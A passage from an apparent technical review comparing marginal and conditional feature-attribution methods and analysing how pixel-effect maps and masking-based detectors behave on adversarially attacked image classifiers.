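Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal averaging using an abstract version of the two wall pixels. Their function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For $x_2 = 1$, conditional averaging gives the second input an effect of 1/2 even though the function ignores it, while marginal averaging gives it an effect of zero.

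They also work out the Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. When both inputs are 1, conditional averaging gives each a credit of 1/4, while marginal averaging gives 1/2 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. They were responding to SHAP, a popular software package for computing such values. Its inventors had defined the values by conditional averaging but approximated them with marginal averages, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to bring them closer to the conditional ones.

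Their numerical tests add little to the argument. They ran both methods on random linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and marginal averaging had the smaller errors. But they measured error against $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the input's weight times its distance from the mean. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), marginal averaging computes exactly this quantity for a linear function, so conditional averaging could not have had smaller errors.

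Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a better reason to distrust conditional averaging. If a linear model gives weights of 0 and 1 to two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$, conditional averaging still credits the first input with $\tfrac{\rho}{2}x_1$, although it has no effect on the output. When $\rho = 0.9$ and both inputs are one standard deviation above their means, the first input gets 0.45 and the second gets 0.55. Rozenfeld shows that these credits are an average over two causal models, one in which the first input causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Neither model applies to neighbouring pixels, because neither pixel causes the other.

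### The objection from impossible images

An obvious weakness of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on cases that could not occur. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model has to extrapolate to such cases, so they consider explanations based on its outputs unreliable. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the same objection about pixels. Keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling in the rest from another digit usually produces an image that is not a digit. The network never trained on anything like it, so nothing constrains its output there.

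Frye and colleagues support the complaint with several experiments. In one, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on the difference between its outputs when the input for sex was set to 1 and to 0. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate, but its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value hardly changed. An ACE would have fallen too, because the penalty reduces the difference that the ACE averages.

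Reporting an effect of zero is a serious failure if the concern is discrimination, since the network can still infer sex from the other inputs. But zero is the correct answer when studying attacks, because an attacker can't use an input if changing it no longer changes the output.

A more convincing experiment by Frye and colleagues used generated cases with twenty noisy readings of one hidden variable, which is either 0 or 1. In normal cases all twenty readings agree, and in outliers the first five contradict the rest. A detector told the two apart perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five readings. The marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. They failed because the method mixes readings from different cases, and mixing two normal cases often produces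 an outlier like the one being explained.

An ACE map would also fail here, though for a different reason. Computing a single ACE changes only one reading, so it involves much less mixing. But 0 and 1 play symmetric roles in these data, and for a detector that respects the symmetry, setting a reading to 0 has the same average effect as setting it to 1. Normal cases and outliers would therefore get the same map, apart from noise. A reading is suspicious when it disagrees with the others, and the ACE loses that information by averaging over the other readings.

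Frye and colleagues also drew maps for a network that classified MNIST digits with 98% accuracy. The conditional maps showed the pen strokes clearly, whereas the marginal maps were fainter and more spread out. This difference is weak evidence for conditional averaging because pixels on the same stroke are correlated, so a conditional map can show the whole stroke even if the network uses only part of it. They also report a lower error for the conditional method (0.0121 against 0.0448), but that error measures how accurately a subset of the pixels predicts the network's output, which conditional averaging is designed to optimize.

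The objection is weaker for the ACE of a single pixel, because changing one pixel in a photograph departs from the data much less than pasting half of one digit onto half of another. But the pixel's new value may never occur at that position in the data. For example, the corners of MNIST images are always black. In a fully connected network that receives black as 0, the weights attached to a corner pixel get no training signal from the data, so they stay at their random starting values unless some other part of training shrinks them. The ACE of a white corner pixel then measures the effect of random weights that the network never learned from data.

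That would be useless for explaining how the network reads digits. But an attacker can brighten the corner, and then the leftover weights do affect the score. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes this argument more generally, saying that behaviour on unrealistic inputs is part of what an intervention tests and not an error in the method. Goodfellow and colleagues compare image classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but fake on improbable ones. Since attacks use improbable images, an explanation confined to natural ones would leave out the images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

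### A compromise between the two averages

One of the measures that Borgonovo and colleagues propose stays closer to real images without giving credit to pixels the classifier ignores. It builds on accumulated local effects (ALE). To compute an ALE curve, one takes the images in which the pixel is already close to some value, moves the pixel a small step, and averages the change in output. One repeats this for each step along the pixel's range and adds up the averages.

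The slope of the ALE curve at $a$ is the average gradient over images whose pixel value is close to $a$. Kancheti and colleagues showed that the slope of the ACE curve is the average gradient over all images after the pixel is set to $a$. A pixel that the network ignores has a gradient of zero everywhere, so both methods assign it zero effect.

Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$ and the two pixels are always equal, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The three methods give different curves for the first pixel.

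| Method | Curve, up to a constant | Change from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (marginal) | $a/2$ | 0.050 |
| ALE | $a^2/2$ | 0.095 |
| Conditional average | $a^2$ | 0.190 |

In the image $(0.9, 0.9)$, brightening only the first pixel to 1 adds 0.09 to the output. ALE comes closest to this value because it averages over images that resemble this one. The conditional average is about twice as large because it also includes the effect of the second pixel brightening. The ACE is too small because it includes many images in which the second pixel is dark.

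### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional averaging should depend on what one wants to explain. In their first example, a model predicts whether people will default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal averaging, since that ranking didn't lead them to change inputs that the model ignores.

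In their second example, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional averaging found more of the 40, because it spread credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. The researcher here wants to learn about biology and doesn't care which of several equally accurate models training produced. Chen and colleagues add that marginal averaging can give a similar benefit if the model itself is trained to share weight among correlated genes.

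An attacked image is much more like the loan application than the genes, because the question is which inputs changed this classifier's decision. Another classifier trained on the same data might have labelled the image correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise recommends the interventional version for debugging. The dispute continues for other uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) called the choice a catch-22, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal replacement by default but also examines conditional replacement.

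### Effects in the model and in the world

A marginal average describes the effect of editing the model's input numbers, not of changing the things those numbers represent, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also stresses. For example, switching on a lamp in a room brightens thousands of pixels together, and no single pixel's ACE predicts what the classifier will do.

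In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues regard this restriction as a defect. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. Marginal averaging gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Marginal averaging captures only direct effects, so it leaves out the season's influence on rentals through the temperature. Their own method lets a change in season alter the temperature.

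This criticism is weak for images because pixels do not cause one another. When two inputs are related only through a common cause, Heskes and colleagues' own method gives the same result as marginal averaging.

It is tempting to go further and treat a pixel with a large ACE as part of what makes the picture a picture of a dog. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when an inference of this kind is valid. They prove that an input has a nonzero average effect in the model exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome in the world, provided that four conditions hold:

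- the statistical dependences in the data match the true causal structure,
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly,
- every direct cause of the outcome is among the inputs, and
- no input is an effect of the outcome.

For an image classifier, the label is treated as the outcome and the pixels as its causes. If the pixels with nonzero effects lie mostly in the background, one should not trust the classifier. A classifier that mislabels an image a person reads easily is not reproducing the right probabilities for that image. This failure occurs exactly where an adversarial attack succeeds, so the effects of attacked pixels are effects only in the model.

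### Average and individual effects

The case for marginal averaging establishes where the other pixels' values should come from if we average over them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also argue that we should average, because a pixel's effect in a single image depends on that image's other pixels. They call this dependence a bias.

Their main example is $y = ab$. With the baseline $(2, 2)$, integrated gradients credits $a$ with about 3.5 at the input $(3, 5)$ and about 51 at $(3, 100)$. They regard this difference as misleading because $a$ is 3 and its baseline is 2 in both cases.

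The two numbers are easy to derive. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes integrated gradients as an average of individual effects, each from a tiny increase in the input somewhere on the line from baseline to input. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, and $a$ moves by 1, so the credit for $a$ is the average of $b$ along the line:

$$\frac{2 + 5}{2} = 3.5, \qquad \frac{2 + 100}{2} = 51.$$

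And $a$ does matter more in the second case. Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the product when $b$ is 5, and 100 when $b$ is 100. If $b$ averages 20 over the data, the ACE of $a = 3$, with 2 as the reference value, is 20 for both inputs. That is four times the true effect in the first case and a fifth of it in the second.

Wang and colleagues repeat the claim that individual effects are "biased", which is a misleading word here. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs on average from the quantity being estimated. The average effect of changing a pixel from one value to another is the mean of the individual effects of that change, so the effect in a randomly drawn image is an unbiased estimate of the average. An individual effect looks wrong only if one wants the average but has a single image.

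Chattopadhyay and colleagues give a second example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(5, 1000)$. The gradient is 1,000 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, although in their view $x_2$ contributes more to the output of 5,000. It isn't clear that it does, since setting either input to zero makes the output zero. They grant that gradients measure how much the output would change if one perturbed an input, which is what an attacker wants to know.

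They also point out that a gradient can be zero in a flat region of the function even though the input matters. This is a good argument against relying on derivatives, but it doesn't support averaging over images, because one can instead make a larger change to the pixel in the same image and measure the result.

Their experiment on synthetic sequences seems at first to support the average. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences whose class depended only on the first three entries. For a test sequence, the ACE of the third entry was 0, while integrated gradients gave it 0.2. They then replaced one entry at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the third entry changed no predictions, which is consistent with its ACE of 0.

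The ACE was larger for the second entry (0.72) than for the first (0.48), but replacing the first entry changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9. Integrated gradients ranked the first entry higher. The comparison is loose, since the maps describe one sequence and the counts describe a million. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the integrated-gradients value of 0.2 for the third entry to correlations between the inputs. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because integrated gradients never use the distribution of the data. A nonzero value means that the network's output responds to the third entry somewhere along the path, perhaps too weakly to change a label.

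### When the average hides the effect

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show how badly an average can go wrong. Leaving out the noise they added, their function is

$$f = 0.2\,x_1 - 5\,x_2 + 10\,x_2\,\mathbb{1}[x_3 \ge 0],$$

where the last factor is 1 if $x_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each input is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope in $x_2$ is −5 in half of the cases and +5 in the other half. When Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to 1,000 samples and plotted the average curve for $x_2$, it was almost flat, even though $x_2$ strongly affects nearly every prediction.

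Their remedy is to draw one curve per case. If the function is the sum of a part that depends only on the chosen input and a part that depends only on the others, the curves are all parallel, and a change has the same effect in every case. Curves that diverge or cross show that the chosen input interacts with the others. In a model of house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the individual curves mostly rose in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones. At the end of the curves, some differed by up to 14% of the range of prices.

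Nobody can inspect 784 bundles of curves, let alone 50,000, but a second map can show the standard deviation of each pixel's effects across individual images, much as Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the derivatives below their curves. Where the standard deviation is large compared with the ACE, the ACE is a poor guide to the pixel's effect in any single image.

The average is still useful because it summarises how a classifier treats a pixel in general, and the same curves serve for every new image. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) would class the question of why the classifier mislabelled a particular image as a counterfactual query, which asks how the output for an observed input would have differed under an intervention, with everything else about the case held fixed. An average over other images does not hold everything else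 fixed, so it answers a different question.

### What happens to the map under attack

The consequences for adversarial images follow directly from the definition. Let $x$ be the clean image and $x' = x + d$ the adversarial one, and write $E_i(a)$ for the interventional expectation of a logit $Z$ when pixel $i$ is set to $a$. The attack changes the pixel's ACE by

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{ACE}_i(x'_i) - \mathrm{ACE}_i(x_i) = E_i(x'_i) - E_i(x_i).$$

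The baseline is the same in both terms, so it cancels. Within the image, $\Delta_i$ depends only on the clean and attacked values of pixel $i$. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.4 to 0.5, the pixel's ACE changes by the same amount whether the image shows a cat or a fire engine, and whether or not the attack also changed the pixels around it. A pixel that the attack does not change has $\Delta_i = 0$, even if changes elsewhere in the image have made the network much more sensitive to it.

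When do these changes add up to the attack's full effect? Suppose the network is additive, so that $Z(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$ for some functions $g_i$. Then $E_i(a)$ is $g_i(a)$ plus a constant, and

$$\sum_i \Delta_i = \sum_i \big[g_i(x'_i) - g_i(x_i)\big] = Z(x') - Z(x).$$

The functions $g_i$ can have any shape, so the network need not be linear, but the equation generally fails if the network isn't additive. For example, suppose $f = x_1 x_2$ again and both pixels average 0.5 over the data. An attack that moves the image from $(0.8, 0.8)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$ raises the output from 0.64 to 0.81, a change of 0.17. Each pixel's ACE rises by only $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, for a total of 0.10.

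The missing 0.07 has two sources. Each pixel has a slope of 0.8 in the clean image, compared with the average slope of 0.5, and this difference accounts for 0.06. The remaining 0.01 is the interaction between the two changes, $0.1 \times 0.1$. So most of the error comes from averaging over other images, and that part would exist even if the attack had altered only one pixel. In a real image the interactions could be much larger in total, because there are far more pairs of pixels than pixels.

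Goldstein and colleagues' function is an extreme case. A gradient-sign attack uses the slope at the image it is attacking, so it raises $x_2$ by 0.1 if $x_3$ is positive and lowers it by 0.1 if $x_3$ is negative. Either change raises the output by 0.5 without changing the ACE of $x_2$, because averaging discards the sign of $x_3$.

The changes in ACE add up only if the network is nearly linear around each image and a pixel's weight is about the same from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave almost linearly, but their argument requires only the first condition. A network of ReLUs, for example, is exactly linear within each region of image space but can have quite different weights in different regions.

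### A linear example with 784 pixels

A linear classifier has none of these difficulties, and its ACE maps are as accurate as they can be, but they still don't single out any pixels as responsible.

Consider a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels and let the score be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of its only rival. The label is correct as long as the score is positive. Each of the 784 pixels has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and the clean image has a score of 3. The attack changes every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score. (Suppose that all clean values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so that there is room for the change.)

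Each pixel lowers the score by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. Together they lower it by $784 \times 0.005 = 3.92$, so the score falls from 3 to −0.92 and the label flips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that small effects from each coordinate can add up to more than the classifier's margin. Here the attack only needed to change each pixel by more than $3/39.2$, or about 0.077, which is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

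Restoring one pixel to its clean value raises the score from −0.92 to −0.915, and the label stays wrong. Restoring 184 pixels brings the score to exactly zero, so recovering the correct label takes 185, nearly a quarter of the image. Any 185 pixels will do. All the pixels contributed equally to the misclassification and no small group was enough to matter, so no particular pixels can be singled out as the cause.

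If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, each pixel still shifts the score by 0.005, but the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$, 28 times smaller than the effect of the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues use this cancellation to explain why training on random noise does little to protect a network. A map of the *sizes* of the changes in ACE would look identical for the harmless noise and the attack.

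### How to read an effect map

The noise example shows why a map should include signs. A positive ACE means that the pixel's present value gives a higher output than the baseline, not that brightening the pixel would raise the output. A black pixel with a negative weight has a positive ACE, but brightening it lowers the output.

Frye and colleagues colour positive values red and negative values blue, which works well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cut off the negative values in their sequence maps. Cutting off the negative changes in the 784-pixel example would leave an empty picture, because every pixel lowers the score of the correct label.

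Interpreting the map also requires knowing which output it describes. A label changes when the logit $Z_t$ of a wrong class overtakes the logit $Z_y$ of the correct class, so the relevant output is usually the difference $Z_t - Z_y$. Suppose the attacked value of a pixel raises the "dog" and "cat" logits by 0.02 each. The pixel will stand out in the map for either class, but it leaves the difference between their logits unchanged. Because averaging is linear, subtracting the map for $Z_y$ from the map for $Z_t$ gives the map for the difference. The same subtraction for probabilities gives a map of the difference in probability, which is harder to interpret because each probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

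A map shows each pixel's ACE at its current value, so the maps of the clean and adversarial images show slightly different points on the same curves and will look nearly alike. In the linear example, a pixel with a weight of 0.05 and a clean value of 0.8 has an ACE of $0.05 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.015$ in the clean image. The attack lowers the pixel to 0.7, and its ACE becomes 0.010. Someone who sees only the second map finds a pixel that supports the correct label, even though the attack reduced that label's score by lowering the pixel.

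A difference map, which plots $\Delta_i$ for every pixel, solves this problem. It shows −0.005 for this pixel and for all the others. The baseline cancels, as does most of the original picture's contribution to the map. Using each pixel's clean value as the reference gives the difference map in a single step, since Reddy and colleagues define the ACE relative to a chosen reference value and Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow this. Clean and attacked maps printed side by side need the same colour scale, because stretching each map to its own full range can hide a real change or exaggerate a tiny one.

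To check how much of the attack a difference map accounts for, one can compare the sum of the $\Delta_i$ with $Z(x') - Z(x)$ for the same output, which takes only two runs of the network. The two are equal in the linear example. In the two-pixel product the map accounts for 0.10 out of 0.17, and for the attack on $x_2$ in Goldstein and colleagues' function it accounts for nothing. A large gap proves that the map has missed something, but a small gap is only mildly reassuring because errors at different pixels can cancel.

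## Experiments that mask pixels in attacked images

Most experimenters have used a more direct method than computing difference maps. They black out part of an attacked image and record the classifier's output. They mainly wanted to detect attacks, so they tested whether masking affects the output differently for attacked images than for clean ones. It usually does, but it is much less clear that the difference comes from the pixels that caused the misclassification.

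### Effects of units inside the network

Yang, Liu and colleagues borrowed their measure of effects inside the network from Harradon and colleagues, who compress a layer's activations with an autoencoder. This small network sits between two layers of the trained classifier. It turns the activations into a code, rebuilds them from it and passes the result to the rest of the classifier. Yang, Liu and colleagues used an autoencoder with five convolutional layers and the code in the middle.

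Harradon and colleagues train the autoencoder with three penalties. The first is the total absolute difference between the original and reconstructed activations. The second measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change when the autoencoder is inserted. They weight the second much more heavily, so the autoencoder may alter the activations as long as it preserves the predictions. The third favours sparse, spatially smooth codes that a person might be able to interpret. They intervene on the code because zeroing raw neurons can produce activations that no image would produce, whereas the decoder should turn an altered code into more plausible activations.

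An intervention sets one unit of the code to zero. In simplified notation, the effect of a unit's value $u$ on the probability of class $c$, and the expected effect of the unit, are

$$\mathrm{Effect}(u) = P(c \mid do(u)) - P(c), \qquad \sum_u P(u \mid Z)\,\mathrm{Effect}(u),$$

where $Z$ is the evidence, meaning whatever one already knows about the case.

This measure differs from the ACE in how it is calculated, as well as in where it is applied in the network. Suppose a unit is on in half of all images, the class has probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.5 when it is off, and nothing else links the unit to the class. Switching the unit from off to on has an average effect of 0.4. This measure instead compares each value of the unit with the class's overall probability of 0.7, so on has an effect of 0.2 and off has an effect of −0.2, which average to zero. Harradon and colleagues weight these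 effects by how likely each value is given the observed output. The unit is on in 64% of the images that receive the label, so the expected effect becomes 0.057.

In this simple case the second number can never be negative, because it equals the variance of the class probability across the unit's values, divided by the overall class probability. But Yang, Liu and colleagues report several negative values. These could come from shared causes further back in the network, a different choice of evidence, or sampling error. They don't establish which of these applies, so the signs are hard to interpret.

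### Testing the claim that the effect reveals attacks

Yang, Liu and colleagues used three classifiers: CheXNet, a 121-layer network that looks for up to 14 diseases in chest X-rays; a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures; and VGG16 for the ImageNet photographs. They measured the expected effects of chosen units on unaltered images, on images with a random 10% masked, and on attacked images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to $\epsilon = 0.3$, which is more than 40 times the step that fooled GoogLeNet if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

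The table shows the effects, in millionths, of the units for which they report all three conditions. These units are inside the network, identified by level and node, so the numbers are not the effects of pixels.

| Data | Unit (level, node) | Undisturbed | Random masking | Single-step gradient-sign attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10, 7 | 13,775 | −12 | −5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2, 3 | 495 | −19 | −8.0 |
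| Fashion-MNIST | 2, 7 | 246 | −41 | −26 |
| ImageNet | 3, 2 | 420 | 61 | −52 |
| ImageNet | 9, 10 | 8,932 | 72 | −289 |
| ImageNet | 13, 6 | 676 | 2.4 | −69 |

They conclude that the effect is highly sensitive to adversarial perturbations and could be used to identify them. They are right about the sensitivity, since every unit's effect collapses under attack. But it also collapses under random masking, and for the X-ray unit and both clothing units, the values under masking and under attack have the same sign and similar sizes. A detector based on this collapse would probably also flag images that had not been attacked, such as those taken through a dirty lens.

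The sign of the effect varies between attacks. The gradient-sign attack gives a negative effect in all six rows, while masking on ImageNet gives a positive one. On the X-ray unit, projected gradient descent gives −4.0 millionths, the basic iterative method gives 43 millionths, and an attack that pushes a few pixels to their extreme values gives 78 millionths. The first two are nearly the same procedure, since both repeat small gradient-sign steps, so their signs should agree if the sign reflects something stable about attacks. Values this small may be little more than noise around zero, but it is impossible to tell without error bars.

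The collapse may come from the sigmoid function that CheXNet uses to convert each disease's logit into a probability, because the function is nearly flat at both ends. A unit that raises the logit by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but raises a probability of 0.0001 by only about 0.00001. If masking or an attack pushes the probability close to 0 or 1, the unit's effect on it can shrink to millionths even if its effect on the logit is unchanged. Measuring effects on logits would have ruled this out.

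A detector also needs a number for each image and a threshold, but the paper reports neither detection rates nor how much the effect varies across images. Its tables also contain errors that reduce confidence in them. For example, two different X-ray units have the same undisturbed effect to all five printed digits.

### The causal effect map

Yang, Liu and colleagues also drew a causal effect map and set it beside a class activation map of the same chest X-ray. They argue that the activation map barely reveals the attack because X-rays look so similar, while the causal effect map responds to it. Their conference slides show the map next to the ground truth and refer to an interview with a doctor.

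They describe the construction in one sentence, as pixel weights that come from the causal effect. They measured the effects of units, so a bright spot presumably marks a place where an influential unit is active, not necessarily one where changing the pixel would change the diagnosis. They also give no score for the overlap with the ground truth or for how much either map changes under attack, so the comparison relies on a few pictures.

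They call the causal effect a robust index for understanding networks, but they also praise its sensitivity to attacks. These claims are in some tension, because robustness and sensitivity can be useful for different purposes. An explanation of an attacked image should differ from that of the clean one, because the classifier has made a different decision. It is harder to tell whether the explanation differs in the right places, and a side-by-side picture is not enough to show this.

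### Masking the pixels with the highest attributions

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) masked carefully chosen pixels. They hypothesised that an attack succeeds by giving a few pixels great influence, so masking those pixels should undo it.

They first compute the integrated gradients of the predicted label, using a black image as the baseline. They discard pixels with negative values, rank the rest, and black out a growing fraction of them, highest first, until the label changes. If the label changes early, they count the image as adversarial. The method needs no training data or examples of attacks.

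On MNIST, blacking out the top 10% left 94% of clean labels unchanged, and the top 20% left 81% unchanged. At 20%, between 53% and 72% of the adversarial images changed label, depending on the attack. The ImageNet results come from much lighter masking:

| Images | Labels changed after masking the top 0.4% |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| Single-step gradient sign, three strengths | 71–76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 71% |
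| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 97% |

DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In a 224 by 224 image, 0.4% is about 200 pixels, so these differences are striking. Still, a test based on them would mostly flag clean images. If 10 images in 1,000 are adversarial, the test would at best catch nearly all 10 and would also flag about 327 clean ones, so only 3% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

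Visible patches gave the clearest results. Jha and colleagues placed banana, toaster and baseball patches on 1,000 photographs and kept the 347, 376 and 747 images, respectively, that fooled the Inception network. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label in 99.7%, 98.1% and 99.2% of these. Most of the masked pixels lay on the patch, as expected if the patch caused the error. At Inception's usual input size, the mask covers at most a seventh of the 50-by-50-pixel baseball patch, so destroying a small part of the patch is enough to break the attack. Smaller patches were easier to expose than larger ones.

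Jha and colleagues use a theorem to justify checking only the largest mask at each step. They argue that if masking some of the top pixels changes the label, masking all of them does too. The proof assumes that removing a pixel with a positive attribution always lowers the label's score, which may not hold when pixels interact. For example, suppose the label holds while the score $0.1 - 0.6x_1 - 0.6x_2 + 2.1x_1x_2$ is positive. At the image $(1, 1)$, both pixels have an attribution of 0.45. Masking one lowers the score from 1.0 to −0.5 and changes the label, but masking both gives 0.1 and restores the label. Enlarging the mask gradually catches some of these cases, but not all.

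### What masking shows about concentration

For patches, these results support the hypothesis that a few pixels account for most of the attack's effect, but there the attacker had already put the perturbation in one place. The results don't show this for perturbations spread over the whole image, because they can also arise when the effect isn't concentrated in a few pixels, as in the linear classifier with 784 pixels.

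In that example, each pixel has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, the clean image has a score of 3, and an attack of 0.1 per pixel lowers the score to −0.92. If every clean pixel is mid-grey, at 0.5, the attack raises the pixels with negative weights to 0.6, which gives them the highest attributions for the wrong label, 0.03 each. Blacking out 31 of them, or 4% of the image, restores the correct label. In the clean image, the highest attributions for the correct label are 0.025 each, and changing the label requires blacking out 121 pixels, or 15% of the image.

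Masking 10% of the image would therefore separate clean from adversarial images perfectly, even though every pixel contributed 0.005 to the attack. The test works because the wrong label's margin in the adversarial image is 0.92, while the correct label's margin in the clean image was 3. Five sixths of the 0.03 that each masked pixel contributes comes from its original brightness.

Jha and colleagues could have checked for this by masking the same number of random pixels. Yang, Liu and colleagues did mask at random, but they had no ranking to compare it with. Another thing to watch is the label that appears afterwards. Jha and colleagues count any change, and a change need not be a recovery. When *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) added random noise to adversarial images, its experiments often led to a third class, neither the attacker's nor the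 original one. (The choice of black as the fill value raises problems of its own.)

### Leave-one-out effects

The closest anyone has come to mapping the effects of single pixels in attacked images is a detector called ML-LOO. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, blacked out one pixel value at a time and recorded the loss of probability for the predicted class:

$$\phi_i = F_c(x) - F_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

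This is the individual effect of setting the pixel to black, with the sign reversed. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values, so a full map takes 3,073 runs of the network.

The maps of adversarial images had more widely spread values than those of clean images. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flagged images with a large range. This worked for adversarial images near the decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores, but failed for those that the network misclassified with high confidence. They therefore computed the same spread for neurons in the middle layers, which required no extra runs, and combined the results with a logistic regression.

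They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also report how many attacks a detector finds while flagging only 1% of clean images. The table gives both measures for a ResNet, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | AUC, trained on this attack | Found at 1% false alarms | AUC, trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack | Found at 1% false alarms |
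|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | – | – |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.992 | 72% |
| Boundary attack | 0.997 | 92% | 0.994 | 82% |
| Saliency map attack | 0.981 | 46% | 0.984 | 45% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.999 | 96% | 0.879 | 21% |
| Single-step gradient sign | 0.997 | 82% | 0.796 | 4% |

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. On one network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the detector had an AUC of 0.958 for Carlini and Wagner's attack but found only 7% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

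The right-hand columns are more informative about causes. A detector trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack also works well on DeepFool and the boundary attack, which likewise seek the smallest perturbation that works. It does badly on the two gradient-sign attacks, which use the full perturbation allowed and can push an image far past the decision boundary. One would see this pattern if the detector had partly learned to recognise images near a decision boundary.

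The sigmoid example shows how this could happen, at least for the simple version of the detector. Suppose masking a pixel shifts the logit by 0.1 in two images, one with a class probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.999. The pixel's effect on the probability is then about 250 times larger in the first image. A wide spread of effects may therefore reflect only the low confidence of the network's prediction.

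### Shapley signatures

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector of adversarial images from Shapley values for the units in the last layer before the output. They chose this layer because its units represent high-level features. For CIFAR-10 the layer has 64 units, and each unit has a Shapley value for each of the ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers. They trained a small network to distinguish the signatures of clean images from those of adversarial ones.

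The AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. They then left one attack at a time out of the training set and tested on that attack, and the AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. In a two-dimensional plot, clean images formed ten clusters, one for each class, and adversarial images formed a separate cluster.

Fidel and colleagues suggest, speculatively by their own account, that attacks change fragile features and leave robust ones alone. When an attack made the network classify a car as a cat, the car's signature kept two of the five distinctive rows that clean cars have and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. A simpler explanation is also possible. The last layer of such a network computes the logits as a weighted sum of activations, so the Shapley values for the logits would be a rescaled copy of those activations, and a detector trained on the raw activations might do equally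 well. Fidel and colleagues don't report that comparison for their own networks.

### Are adversarial images simply near a boundary?

In the linear example, masking reveals the attack because the adversarial image has a smaller margin than the clean one. The same difference in margin could confound every experiment in this section. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance might move it back.

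*ADDMU* (2022) demonstrated the problem for text classifiers. Two leading detectors mostly caught adversarial examples in which the top two classes had similar probabilities. The remedy was to continue the attack until the wrong class reached a set probability. Both detectors did worse than random guessing on these far-boundary examples.

Yang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar control on images. They varied the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack so that the adversarial images had about the same range of confidence as the clean ones, then retrained the detectors on the resulting images. The AUC of ML-LOO fell from 0.995 to 0.840, and the share of attacks it detected at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 86% to 25%. The AUCs of two other detectors fell from above 0.96 to about 0.65. With projected gradient descent, ML-LOO's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.953. Part of the drop may be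 due to the greater variety of attacks in the mixture, but confidence seems to account for much of the detectors' original success, though clearly not all of ML-LOO's.

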